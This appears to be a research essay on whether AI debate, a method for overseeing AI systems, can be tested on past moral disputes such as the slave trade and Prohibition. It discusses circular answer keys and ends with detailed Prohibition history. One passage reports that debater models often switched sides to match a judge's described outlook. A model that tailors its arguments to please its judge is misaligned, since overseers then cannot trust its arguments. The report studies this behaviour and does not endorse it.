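# Hindsight and circularity in testing AI debate against past moral reforms

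## What the test is and why anyone would want it

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI system, picks the winner. Debate was designed for questions that the judge could not answer well alone, and moral questions are an obvious candidate. But it is especially hard to tell whether debate works on moral questions, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to check the verdicts against.

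One suggested way to test AI debate is a retrodiction test, which checks the method on questions that once divided people but that most now consider closed, such as whether Britain should have abolished its slave trade. The aim is to find out whether debate before judges of the time would have favored the changes that people now approve of. If debate could have persuaded an eighteenth-century judge to give up an error of that period, perhaps it can also correct errors that people make today.

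### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the protocol as a game between two agents. Both see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards an agent only for winning. Nobody has to define honesty for the agents. The hope is that lying will be a bad strategy, because the opponent gains by exposing the lie.

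"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know about passports beforehand or hear every consideration about both places. If the agents are skilled, each picks the strongest objection available, so the line of argument they pursue is evidence about the lines they left out.

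Everything rests on the claim that in this game a lie is harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues offered some mathematics in its favor. Let *H* be a judge that can carry out only quick checks, and *q* a question. A debate answers yes when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when the first agent has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₁), the first agent has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge says yes. Handed a single answer to check, such a judge can deal with the class of problems that computer scientists call NP. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The theorem takes the judge's own last step for granted, though. On a question about numbers that step is arithmetic. On a moral question it may be the judge's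 sense of whose suffering counts, and plenty of judges in history had that wrong.

The accompanying experiment used a much simpler task, recognizing handwritten digits. A program trained to identify each digit from six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Two agents that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the program, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

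### Scoring debate on questions of fact

Later experiments moved to natural language, and scoring stayed simple on factual questions. The experimenter holds an answer key, the list of verdicts that count as correct, and hides it from the judge. The judge answers once before the debate and once after. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the key.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, built an answer key from 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, with 10 narrower questions about each. For every question they wrote one true and one false statement, and two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them over three turns of at most 100 words. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. They also had about half the judges start with a false general belief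 about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. This makes the study unusually relevant to moral history, where the interesting judges are those who start with a mistaken view.

When people read a debate and then answered the same question again, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The accuracy reached after debate is still modest, since random guessing would get 50%. Pooling several judges' verdicts and weighting them by confidence did better, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them, which they acknowledge as a weakness in the answer key.

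Among AI judges, the effect of debate varied by model. With no planted belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be chance) and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A retrodiction test needs a stand-in for judges from the 1780s, and the easiest one to obtain is an AI model told to hold the views of the period. These figures suggest that the result could depend heavily on which model is used.

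An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), used claims on which people already had strong feelings. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views about COVID-19, assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser made little difference (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The skeptics gained as much from debate as the others did, so a strong prior opinion did not by itself prevent judges from changing their minds.

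### What goes missing on questions of value

These percentages can't be calculated without an answer key. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) pointed out that people want debate for problems that have no other source of truth, and that without such a source there is no way to measure whether debate produced the correct answer. The paper also treats debate as an amplifier, which may make a biased judge less biased if they are willing to adjust, or more biased if they enjoy hearing the bias confirmed. Irving and colleagues had already conceded that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it on complex moral questions. They wondered whether argument can change people's moral sentiments when those are wrong to begin with.

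Without an answer key, researchers can still measure whether a model defends its own earlier answer and how often it persuades a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), from the same group that ran the 507-judgment experiment, measured both in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which four AI models held to their answers when the wording changed. In one question, a scientist learns that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to go on. Before a debate, the researchers described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's earlier answer and asked the model which side it would defend. Models frequently switched to the judge's side when given this description, but rarely switched without it. They also persuaded the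 judge more often when they argued for their original answer.

The judge in those debates was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to stay objective. It tended to pick the same side of a dilemma no matter who was arguing. In one debate format, it made 24 judgments on each scenario, with 84.5% agreement among them. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior opinions strongly influenced its decisions, but they acknowledge that they could not compute whether those opinions were correct.

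Other measurements have the same limitation. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes models arguing in pairs, with no separate judge, over 1,000 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Before GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exchanged any arguments, GPT-4.1 sided with the poster in 78.8% of cases and Claude in 55.6%. An experiment like this can measure how far the two models move toward each other, but not which one started closer to the right answer. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments became more decisive and more consistent, but it also became readier to accept whatever framing a user supplied, and its score fell on a test of matching fables with their morals.

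In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), the host asked Irving what success would mean on a normative question. Irving answered that a test needs a source of truth, and offered two partial ones. First, people are sometimes confident about one feature of the right answer without knowing the rest. For example, two résumés that differ only in whether the name sounds white or Black should get the same response, even if nobody knows whether the applicant deserves an interview, so a debater who wins by exploiting the name has exposed a failure. Second, a test can use two experts who agree on an answer, with a coin toss deciding which of them has to argue the opposite. Both approaches get their source of truth from existing agreement, as does the retrodiction test, which takes it from history.

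### The retrodiction test and its five parts

History has an advantage over résumés and expert panels because it includes whole societies that were badly mistaken by present standards. *ProgressGym* (2024), which is modeled on past moral progress such as the abolition of slavery, warns that training AI systems on present-day human preferences passes on present-day moral blind spots and may help to lock them in. A method that could have exposed a blind spot in the 1780s would therefore be useful now.

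In this report, a proposal is any change in law or moral practice that people argued for, whatever anyone thinks of it today. A reform is a proposal that the speaker judges to be an improvement. Ending the slave trade was a proposal in the 1780s, and calling it a reform assumes it was an improvement, which is what the judge is supposed to decide.

A retrodiction test then has five parts:

- the case, which is a proposal that people once disputed
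- the date and wording, which fix when the imagined debate takes place and what exactly the question asks
- the debaters, two AI systems, one arguing for the proposal and one against
- the judge, a stand-in for someone living at that date
- the answer key, which gives the verdict that counts as correct

In one possible run, an experimenter picks the British slave trade and sets the date at 1785, before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The question is whether Parliament should forbid British ships to carry slaves from Africa. Asking whether Parliament should only regulate the trade, or free the people already enslaved in the colonies, would make a different case. Two copies of one model argue opposite sides, and a third model judges, instructed to reason like a London shopkeeper of the period who has no money in the trade.

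The debater against the ban first claims that the slave trade trains sailors for the navy. The other debater replies that it kills more sailors than it trains, and cites the ships' muster rolls. So far debate is working as its inventors hoped, by narrowing a large dispute to a record the judge could inspect. The debater against the ban then argues that the nation's revenue and the planters' livelihoods outweigh whatever the captives suffer, and the opponent answers that an African's liberty is worth as much as a Londoner's. Muster rolls can't settle that disagreement, so the judge has to weigh it using whatever moral outlook the experimenter wrote into the instructions.

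Suppose the judge decides in favor of the ban. The experimenter checks the answer key, finds the same answer, and records a match. The agreement score is the share of cases that match. The answers in the key come from what people think today, which raises the suspicion that the test is circular.

People want such a score as evidence that debate is truth-tracking. A method is truth-tracking if it tends to reach the correct answer because that answer is correct, so that a different truth would have led to a different verdict. A judge who sides with whoever is asking for change isn't truth-tracking, since he will get the slave trade right but will also approve Prohibition. In the digit experiment, an investigator can test for truth-tracking by swapping the picture of a 5 for a picture of a 7 and seeing whether the verdict changes to match. The slave trade debate can't be tested this way, because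 no one can change the moral truth and run the debate again. The match in the imagined run therefore doesn't show whether the verdict depended on the wrongness of the trade or on something that happened to favor the same answer, such as a modern model's knowledge of how the historical debate ended.

A search in December 2026 found no published full run of the test with AI debaters, so the arguments for and against it are still mostly about its design. The closest experiment found was in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which people talked with an AI model whose knowledge stopped at 1930. Afterward, they gave lower ratings for how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good (4.66, down from 5.49), but their ratings of people today did not change. Talking with a modern model lowered the ratings of people a century ago much less, from 5.54 to 5.39. Talking with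 a model limited to the past can evidently change how people see that past, but this experiment had no opposing debater and no verdict to score.

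## How present-day values become the answer key

The charge that a retrodiction test is circular covers three problems, and fixing one can leave the other two in place. First, people who hold today's values will rank earlier values lower almost by definition. Second, a scorer may treat a later date as a sign of a better view. Third, past debates helped form the opinions now used as the answer key, so the key may already contain part of what the test should be checking.

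### Judging the past by the values of the present

People who write an answer key record the verdicts they accept. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a skeptic who points out that if you accept the mainstream moral views of your own time, you will think them closer to correct than earlier views. The skeptic calls this close to an analytic truth, a statement that is true because of what its words mean. Someone who had absorbed the values of ancient Sparta or of a Virginia plantation would think that our culture had gone wrong.

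Schwitzgebel had already named this the Local Pinnacle Illusion in *Has Civilization Made Moral Progress?* (2012). Suppose one culture endorses values A, B, C and D, while another endorses A, B, E and the opposite of C. Members of the first think the others are wrong about C and care about E when they should care about D. Members of the second have the same complaint in reverse. If the first culture came later, its members will call the difference progress, even though a visitor from the earlier culture would call it decadence.

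In a retrodiction test, the illusion affects the agreement score directly. Suppose AI debate persuades a simulated judge from 1785 to oppose the slave trade and to tolerate divorce and homosexuality. A scorer today would record three matches out of three, while a scorer with conventional opinions from 1785 could read the same transcripts and record none.

History would seem to have moved steadily toward our values even if values had changed at random. Schwitzgebel imagines 26 values, A to Z, each on a scale from −1 to +1. A society at +0.8 on racial equality treats it as a great good, and one at −0.3 thinks people ought to favor their own race. Under what Schwitzgebel calls the Random Walk Theory, each value drifts up or down by chance, and people endorse whatever position their society has reached.

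To see what such a history looks like from its end, take one value that starts at zero and changes once a century. Each change is a random step with average zero and variance σ², independent of the others. After *t* centuries the value is the sum of *t* steps, so its variance is *t*σ². Its position at a later date *T* includes those same *t* steps plus some new ones that have nothing to do with them, so the covariance between the two dates is also *t*σ². The correlation is therefore

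*t*σ² / √(*t*σ² × *T*σ²) = √(*t*/*T*).

With nine centuries, this gives the middle column below. The right-hand column applies the same formula from the standpoint of the first century.

| Century | Correlation with the ninth | Correlation with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
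| 8 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

People in the ninth century look back and see each century resembling their own more than the one before, while people in the first century, if they could look forward, would see a long decline. Yet nothing has improved or got worse, because the steps have no direction. These are averages over many values, so a single value could change quite differently. The formula also ignores the limits at −1 and +1, which would flatten the early part of the curve but leave the rise toward the present.

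Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) that a random walk will look like inevitable progress if your only measure of progress is distance from your current views. He compares this to someone who charts the shrinking difference between past and present, then predicts that the future will differ from the present even less than the present differs from itself.

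Values may not have changed at random. Schwitzgebel proposes looking for trends that last across cultures and many centuries, but accepts that a lasting trend need not be a moral one. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Testing Moral Progress*, arguing that a steady trend is a poor sign of learning. If people could foresee that next year's evidence would make them more favorable to women's suffrage, they should already be more favorable. Rational learners' estimates should therefore wander unpredictably, and a steady drift in one direction suggests some other cause. Hanson suggests wealth, because richer nations share a recognizable cluster of values and nations move toward that cluster as they get richer. On this argument, a clear direction in moral history doesn't show that people were learning.

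*Value evolution*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, makes an even stronger version of the argument. It holds that evidence of moral improvement is impossible, even in principle, because a society that came to think another set of values superior would by then have adopted them. One commenter objected that for most of history people believed values were in decline, as in the Greek Ages of Man and the Hindu Four Yugas. Another answered that those stories describe people failing to live up to standards the storyteller still shares, which is different from thinking the old standards were better.

 

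The claim still seems too strong. A society can discover that its practice violates a principle it already holds, or it can keep a principle and correct a factual mistake. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gives the example of people who always believed that beings as intelligent as themselves deserve equal treatment, and later discover that a group they had excluded is just as intelligent. The direction of that change doesn't depend on the scorer's taste. Such cases give an answer key a somewhat firmer basis, but only where the old disagreement really was about the fact.

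### Treating later as better

A scorer can also build the assumption of progress into the test by using dates. *ProgressGym*, a 2024 framework for training AI systems on the history of moral change, shows how a formula can do this.

Its researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English. For each of the nine centuries from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each period. The researchers used 5,104 questions to represent each model's values as a list of 19 numbers, covering values such as avoiding deception and loyalty to one's group. They compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

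One of the framework's challenges, PG-Predict, tests whether an AI system can anticipate moral change. The system receives the preferences of each century in turn, and a training method updates it each time. The score is

*U* = Σₙ Σₘ max { sim(*s*ₖ, θₙ) : *k* ≥ *m* }.

Here θₙ is the AI system after the update for century *n*, and *s*ₖ is the model that stands in for people of century *k*. The term sim(*s*ₖ, θₙ) is the cosine similarity between their values. For each starting century *m*, the formula takes the highest similarity across *m* and all later centuries. The inner sum adds these maximums over all starting centuries, and the outer sum adds the resulting totals over all updates.

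Suppose one system has similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the first, second and third of three centuries. Its best match is 0.9 whichever century the count starts from, for a total of 2.7. A second system has the same similarities in reverse order, so its best matches are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, for a total of 1.6. Both systems closely resemble one century, but the one that resembles the latest century scores much higher.

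The researchers call this score a measure of progress and describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. That is accurate in a limited sense, since the formula takes its direction from the texts and does not specify that societies should become more democratic or less religious. But it does assume that whatever direction the texts took was progress. If the twenty-first century had brought slavery back, a system that anticipated its return would earn a higher score.

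Using later values as the answer key is fine if the aim is forecasting. A forecast of twentieth-century values is correct if it matches them, whether or not they were an improvement. The test becomes circular only when someone treats a successful forecast as moral insight, which retrodiction tests encourage people to do.

The results also fit a random walk well. On questions of worldview, the researchers found that the century models generally became less alike the further apart they were in time, and read this as a trend of progress. A random walk would produce the same pattern. In a random walk, nobody can predict the next step, so copying the latest values should do as well as extrapolating a trend. With one training method, copying scored 31.7 and the best extrapolation 31.3, out of a stated maximum of 45. With another, extrapolation scored 29.5 and copying 23.3. These results, which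 the researchers describe as exploratory, are too mixed to support either a trend of progress or a random walk.

Better historical models would not remove the assumption. The century models are retrained modern models, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that people could still tell the output of such models from authentic period text. A model trained only on period text, like the one in *Time Machine Experiments*, might be more faithful, but the formula would still favor the latest century.

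A later project, *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026), avoids the word "progress" in its scoring. Ghenis gives language models past results from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and asks them to predict later ones. The score is the average gap between the predicted and actual percentages. Ghenis labels one answer to each question "liberal" but gives no extra credit for predicting a move toward it. An answer key written at the peak of a trend may still differ from one written a few years later, and the later date is no reason to prefer the second. In the survey, the share of Americans who said same-sex relations were not wrong rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, but Ghenis cites more recent research that found support for LGBTQ rights falling on several measures.

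### Past debates inside the answer key

Even a scorer who ignored dates would hold opinions partly shaped by the arguments being tested. Abolitionists argued against the slave trade and persuaded some of their readers, and Parliament eventually banned it. Later generations grew up under the ban and learned at school that the abolitionists had been right. When an AI debater that has learned from the abolitionists' pamphlets repeats their argument, a scorer who went to one of those schools marks the verdict correct, partly because the scorer was taught the argument's conclusion.

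Researchers who evaluate medical tests call a similar problem incorporation bias. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, which serves as the answer key. If the test's own result helps determine that standard, the test looks more accurate than it is. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect failed shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from around the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the X-rays and scans before deciding. A scan that wrongly suggested a shunt had failed could therefore lead them to operate, and the study would count the scan as correct.

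The parallel with AI debate is imperfect because the surgeons used the scans under evaluation, whereas no AI debate took place in 1785. The answer key instead contains the outcome of human debates, and the AI debaters draw on the arguments from those debates. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, makes a useful distinction between incorporation bias and errors that a test and its reference standard share because both rely on the same information. If a dentist and an AI system read the same X-ray, both will miss a lesion that the X-ray doesn't show, even if neither has seen the other's answer.

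The choice of reference standard can make a large difference to how well a dental AI system appears to perform. One commercial system found 92.3% of lesions when the reference standard was two people reading the same X-rays. In another study, which used three-dimensional scans as the reference, the same family of systems found 47.9%. The studies also differed in size and in their patients, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap. A modern AI judge and a modern answer key both draw on a culture that already condemns the slave trade, much as the system and the human readers both relied on the same X-rays. There is no obvious moral equivalent of the three-dimensional scan to check them against.

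Medical researchers can sometimes set the reference diagnosis without using the test they are evaluating. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol* describes a heart failure study in which an expert panel first decides each diagnosis without seeing the results under evaluation. The moral equivalent would be a panel that judged the slave trade without any influence from the arguments that ended it, but everyone alive today has been influenced by them.

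The bias can also penalize a method that is better than human argument. Suppose AI debate correctly persuaded a judge from 1785 that people should stop eating meat. Most people today eat meat, so the answer key would count this as an error. AI debate would therefore score highest by repeating the conclusions human debate has already reached, even when it could improve on them.

The more past debates shaped present values, the more serious the problem is. *Value evolution* claims that people adopt moral advances when these become economically useful to those in power, and explains the end of slavery in the northern United States partly by short growing seasons. Commenters replied that most tropical colonies in the Americas abolished slavery before the United States did. If the general claim still holds, or if Hanson is right about wealth, past arguments would have contributed little to the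 answer key, and incorporation would be a minor worry. The scorer would then have a different worry, because there is no obvious reason to think that values that spread for economic reasons are correct.

AI could make this circularity worse in the future. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a mathematical model of people and an AI system that learn from each other's stated beliefs. Each side treats the other's agreement as new evidence, although that agreement partly reflects its own earlier opinion. In the model, a group of 101 becomes permanently confident of a false belief if people and the AI system discount each other's statements by less than a factor of ten. The model leaves out influences that might correct the error. Still, if people come to rely on AI debate for moral advice, a later answer key drawn from their opinions would have incorporation bias in the strict medical sense.

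### Better reflection and the passage of time

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answers the charge of circularity. Critics had told him that calling the acceptance of homosexuality progress merely judges the past by today's standards. Karnofsky replies that by progress he means changes that count as improvements, either because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, and not whatever changes happen to occur. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what a future version of himself who had reflected and learned more would think of his current choices.

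Karnofsky's definition is a good answer to anyone who assumes that later values are better. A person or a society can become more prejudiced with age, and the definition doesn't require anyone to call that progress. It helps less with the other two problems. Karnofsky tells readers to count the changes they themselves consider progress, and expects most to agree about homosexuality. He says his disagreement with those who see only random change there is too deep for his argument to reach them. That is reasonable in an essay for people who share his starting point, but a scorer who did the same would again be filling in the answer key with verdicts they already accept.

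To apply the distinction, a scorer would need to describe better reflection without mentioning the conclusion it leads to. The criteria might include whether people had learned relevant facts, heard from those a proposal would affect, or noticed a conflict between principles they already held. The scorer would then need historical evidence that these things changed people's minds in the particular case. For the slave trade, it would matter whether opinion shifted after people learned about conditions on the ships, or only after the trade became less profitable.

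The scorer would also have to apply the description to changes they dislike. If people adopted a proposal after careful inquiry and most people now regret it, the scorer couldn't dismiss the inquiry as poor merely because of its outcome. Some changes the scorer approves of would also be left out of the answer key, because they came about through war or commercial interest and the record shows little reflection for or against them.

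If better reflection means that a view has survived open argument, the answer key would consist of the views that won past human debates. A high agreement score would then show mainly that AI debate favors the same views.

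## Choosing the cases: vindicated, regretted and unsettled

Even an answer key that everybody accepted would be of little use if every case had the same answer. Most people asked to name a settled moral dispute will pick a change they admire, such as the end of the slave trade or votes for women. The correct verdict in such cases is always to approve the change, so a judge who approved every proposal would get a perfect score without understanding any of the disputes.

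An investigator who picks cases because of how they ended is selecting on the outcome, and then finds a pattern that the selection created. To avoid this, the test has to include proposals that ended differently. A vindicated cause is a proposal that most people today approve of. A regretted cause is one that people adopted or widely backed and that most people today think was a mistake. An unsettled cause is one on which present opinion is divided, indifferent or absent.

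### How the list decides the winner

In medical testing, sensitivity is the share of sick patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. For a debate protocol, sensitivity is the share of vindicated causes it favors, and specificity is the share of regretted causes it rejects.

An experimenter might test three protocols on 20 past proposals for change, of which 8 are vindicated, 5 regretted and 7 unsettled. The answer key covers only the 13 settled proposals. Protocol A favors all 20 proposals. Protocol B favors 6 of the 8 vindicated proposals and rejects 4 of the 5 regretted ones. Protocol C rejects all 20.

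| Protocol | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct on all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/8 (100%) | 0/5 (0%) | 8/13 (62%) |
| B | 6/8 (75%) | 4/5 (80%) | 10/13 (77%) |
| C | 0/8 (0%) | 5/5 (100%) | 5/13 (38%) |

On vindicated causes alone, A scores 100% and B scores 75%, although A's verdicts don't depend on the arguments. On all 13 settled cases, B gets 10 right and A gets 8. A list of famous failures produces the opposite bias, because C would get every case right by refusing every change. Someone who distrusts moral campaigners could easily compile such a list.

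Mixing the two kinds of case helps, but the proportions still matter. If *p* is the share of settled cases that are vindicated, then

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

A therefore scores *p*, and B scores 0.75*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). A scores higher when *p* is above about 0.76. With 8 vindicated and 5 regretted causes, *p* is 0.62 and B wins. With 10 and 3, and the same sensitivity and specificity, A would narrowly win. Nobody knows the right value of *p*, because finding it would require counting everything people proposed in the period. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is safer.

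The sample is also small. A judge who tossed a coin would get at least 10 of the 13 cases right about 5% of the time, so B's total is fairly good evidence that B does better than guessing. But the same judge would reject at least 4 of the 5 regretted causes about 19% of the time. The test needs more regretted causes than most people can easily name, and even the best-known American example is hard to classify.

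### The case for Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. National Prohibition now has a reputation as a foolish crusade. But *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes temperance, the campaign against drink, as a mass middle-class movement by the mid-1830s, with close ties to antislavery and women's rights. A judge who had learned to trust the people who were right about slavery would have leaned toward Prohibition.

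Supporters of Prohibition compared it to other reforms. In a 1917 congressional speech collected in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *The Debate over the Eighteenth Amendment*, Senator William Kenyon of Iowa declared the saloon "just as certainly doomed as slavery was doomed". In another, Senator Henry Myers of Montana grouped Prohibition with pure-food laws and limits on child labor, which had also faced intense opposition.

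They also had evidence, which the historian Jack Blocker reviews in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, an essay first published in 2006. Americans' annual alcohol consumption rose by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, to 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age, the highest level since the Civil War. New studies linked drink to crime, mental illness and disease, and the American Medical Association came out against using alcohol even as a medicine. Temperance campaigners had spent three quarters of a century on milder remedies, including self-help groups and medical treatment, and had concluded that these didn't work.

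The drink trade also had a reputation for political corruption. The New Republic's *Prohibition as a Warning*, an editorial from the time of ratification, accused it of bribing legislators and packing ballot boxes. It added that many people who doubted that liquor was ruining the nation's health were sure it was ruining the nation's politics.

García-Jimeno (2011), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, reports that the share of US counties under some form of alcohol prohibition rose from at most 15% in 1900 to almost 80% just before the national ban. The county share overstates popular support because the dry areas were mostly rural. By 1918, 31 states had prohibition laws, but Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, note that 52.1% of Americans still lived in states without them.

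The Senate approved the Eighteenth Amendment in August 1917 and the House in December. Party made almost no difference in the House, where 140 Democrats and 138 Republicans voted in favor, and 64 Democrats and 62 Republicans voted against. By January 16, 1919, 36 states had ratified the amendment, which was enough to put it in the Constitution, and the ban took effect a year later. Ten more states eventually ratified it, and only Connecticut and Rhode Island did not.

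The New Republic told opponents of Prohibition to save their money, because there was "no undoing what has been done". An answer key written in 1919 would probably have listed Prohibition as a vindicated cause.

But the votes are weaker evidence of considered moral judgment than they look. The New Republic doubted that a national referendum would have produced a majority, and thought that legislators were afraid to vote on the wrong side of a moral issue. According to Gillman and colleagues, many members of Congress voted for the amendment because they were confident that the states would reject it. Blocker also describes "drinking drys", who wanted to control other people's drinking while continuing to drink themselves.

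### What opponents foresaw

Some arguments against Prohibition were very good. Henry Cabot Lodge, a Republican from Massachusetts, told the Senate in *Speech Against the Eighteenth Amendment* (Lodge, 1917) that everyone would be better off never touching alcohol, but that he would still vote against the ban. He predicted that people would keep drinking and break the law to do it. He expected some beer and wine drinkers to switch to spirits, smugglers to exploit the long borders and coasts, and the states to leave the cost of enforcement to the federal government.

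Much of this happened. Beer drinking collapsed, while spirits drinking rose after declining for three quarters of a century. In 1926 the state legislatures together spent $698,855 enforcing Prohibition, about an eighth of what they spent on fish and game laws, according to American Heritage's *Reflections on the Dry Season* (1990).

Other opponents worried about policing. Representatives Warren Gard and Henry Steele warned in 1917 that enforcement would require a vast number of "liquor spies" with the power to enter any home. Keane (2019) recounts that in April 1919 editors at the Jesuit magazine *America* complained of a small army of detectives and informers already at work in Virginia, which had a state ban. A month later the editors complained that the rich were stocking up while a laborer might soon be unable to get a glass of beer.

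A debater in 1919 could therefore have made a strong case against the ban without knowing anything about the 1920s. But the judge would still have had to pick out the good forecasts. Sensible people changed their minds in both directions. Former president William Howard Taft, for example, predicted dire results in 1918 but later went from opposing the ban to supporting it, as Time's *Prohibition* reported.

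Lodge also compared the coming failure of Prohibition to that of the constitutional amendments that promised political rights to Black Americans, which he called a dead letter. If a judge accepted the general rule that Congress shouldn't pass laws that large parts of the country will defy, he would reject both Prohibition and those amendments, though most people now regard the amendments as vindicated. A protocol that relied on this rule would therefore have higher specificity but lower sensitivity.

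### Drinking, deaths and crime under the ban

No official figures for alcohol consumption exist for the Prohibition years, so researchers have to infer it. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate that drinking first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level and then recovered to 60–70%. In 2011, García-Jimeno estimated a much smaller fall, of about 35% at the lowest point.

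When sales figures resumed after repeal, they showed 0.97 gallons of pure alcohol per adult in 1934, compared with 2.60 in 1906–1910. Some of that gap must be due to the Great Depression, which left people with less to spend. But consumption didn't pass its old peak until the early 1970s, long after the economy had recovered.

Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, at first seem to show that Prohibition succeeded. American Heritage reports that the rate fell from 14.8 deaths per 100,000 people in 1907 to 7.1 in 1920, and stayed at 7.5 or lower for the rest of the decade. Earlier writers credited Prohibition with cutting the rate by as much as half.

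The national ban on alcohol came too late to explain most of the decline in cirrhosis deaths. Dills and Miron found that the decline began slowly in 1908, sped up around 1916, and had almost reached its low point by 1919, before the ban took effect. State bans don't explain the decline either, since the sharpest falls came in states that had not banned alcohol, including New York and Pennsylvania. They suggest other possible causes, including wartime limits on alcohol, a collapse in immigration, and the 1918 influenza epidemic, which may have killed people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis.

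Dills and Miron estimate that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10–20%, after allowing for earlier trends, taxes, income and the age of the population. The estimate is uncertain, because different versions of their calculation gave anything from a 21% increase to a 31% decrease. Deaths attributed directly to alcoholism fell from 7.3 per 100,000 in 1907 to 1.6 in 1919, the year before the ban took effect, then rose to 4.0 in 1927, seven years into it.

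Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, reach a more favorable conclusion about the earlier state laws. They accounted for when each ban took effect and for dry counties inside wet states, and found that the bans significantly reduced deaths. But the historical data on dry counties are poor. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, closely checked the entries for a few states in the county records that Law and Marks used, and found about 75% of those entries wrong.

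Jacks and colleagues instead studied the end of Prohibition, when cities and counties allowed alcohol again at different times, so they could compare places under the same national conditions. They found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6% in cities that allowed alcohol again, or about 3,277 urban deaths a year. They attribute this mostly to fewer poisonings. Bootleggers had been redistilling industrial alcohol, and the federal government had responded by requiring manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, which is highly toxic and very hard to remove.

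The same researchers found a larger effect in the other direction. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, estimate that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol sales and by 4.7% in neighboring dry counties, for a total of 26,960 additional infant deaths. Weighing both results, they conclude that repeal probably harmed public health at the time.

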